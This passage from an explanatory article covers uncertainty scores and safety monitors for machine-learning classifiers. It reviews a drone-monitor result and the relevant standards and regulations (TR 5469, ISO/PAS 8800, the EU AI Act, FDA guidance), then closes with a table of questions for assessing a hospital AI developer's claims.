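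An uncertainty score that correlates moderately with safety can still be useful. An ordinary safety monitor detected 50% of the unsafe drone windows in the test data, and adding the uncertainty score as an input raised this only to 52%. The researchers then used the score to find suspicious examples among the "safe" training windows and relabelled some of them as unsafe. A monitor trained on the new labels detected 81%, though a slightly larger share of its alarms were false. It still missed about 100 of the roughly 550 unsafe test windows, and a safety case would have to account for those misses however well the score correlated with safety.

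### What standards and laws ask for

TR 5469 comes closest to addressing the hospital's problem. It lists dropout, ensembles and softmax outputs as ways to approximate uncertainty, and warns that classifiers "often fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs". It asks developers of a monitor to consider which faults it detects, how those faults appear in use, how different monitors perform and what happens after a detection. But its clauses on monitors, redundancy and statistical evaluation don't set a minimum performance for any uncertainty score or describe how to test whether scores agree.

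The closest requirement concerns redundant networks. If a safety argument relies on them, TR 5469 suggests using simulation to show that they have no common-cause failures, which are failures of several components for the same reason. This is closer to counting shared misses than to measuring a correlation. Networks trained on the same images would be unlikely to meet this demanding standard, since it allows no common failures.

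The report also sorts AI into three classes by how far safety standards can cover it. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall mostly into the second class, where developers can fill the gaps with extra requirements and tests, or the third, for which no adequate set of methods is known. The certification company Nemko explains that the report is guidance and not mandatory.

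Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will contain requirements. DIN's German project page for the first part, *Artificial intelligence*, lists requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that constrain an AI system. The third part consists of examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

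BSI's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, a proposal that the British standards body opened for comment, cites the lack of detail on the subject in existing standards, including TR 5469, as its reason. ISO/IEC registered the project in August 2024 as TS 25223. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (DIN SPEC 92005, 2024) covers uncertainty in machine learning. Its chapter of requirements and recommendations has headings for statistical confidence, calibration and overconfidence, but none for agreement between scores.

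In December 2024, ISO published a specification for carmakers, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). ISO says it is meant partly to help developers build "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk", and that it doesn't focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. According to the trade publication All About Industries, one of the specification's main lessons is that no single metric or final test report can establish safety.

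The EU's AI Act is law, but its wording is more general. Article 14 requires that people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override its output. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", along with robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must state the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Neither article names an uncertainty score, sets a maximum error rate or mentions agreement between scores. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

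The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that developers test performance in patient subgroups and plan how to monitor it after release. FDA guidance isn't legally binding.

A developer could therefore follow much of this guidance without comparing two uncertainty scores, so an assessor who wants to know whether the scores disagree will have to ask the developer.

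### Questions for the developer

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Which harm is referral supposed to prevent, and which errors lead to it? | "It reduces errors in general." The score may catch mostly harmless ones. |
| Did you test exactly the network, score, settings and threshold that are now in use? | "We tested the ensemble, but we run one of its networks to save time." The test was of a different product. |
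| How many accepted cases had confirmed answers, and how many of those were wrong? | "The AUROC is 0.92." This gives neither number. |
| When did you choose the threshold? | "After we saw which one worked best on the test set." The error rate is probably too optimistic. |
| Who confirmed the answers, and had they seen the model's output? | "Our experts reviewed the model's labels." They may have accepted its mistakes. |
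| Which patients or conditions had too few cases for a claim of their own? | "None, because the test set was very large." A large set can still contain hardly any children. |
| How do your scores compare on the wrong outputs alone? | "They correlate strongly, so they confirm each other", or "They correlate weakly, so they complement each other." Neither follows. |
| How many errors did every score miss? | "The radiologists haven't reported any." They don't see the unreferred cases. |
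| What happens if referrals double next month? | "We would raise the threshold." That lets more errors through just when conditions have changed. |
| Which result would make you withdraw the claim? | "We can't think of one, because the model knows when it is uncertain." |
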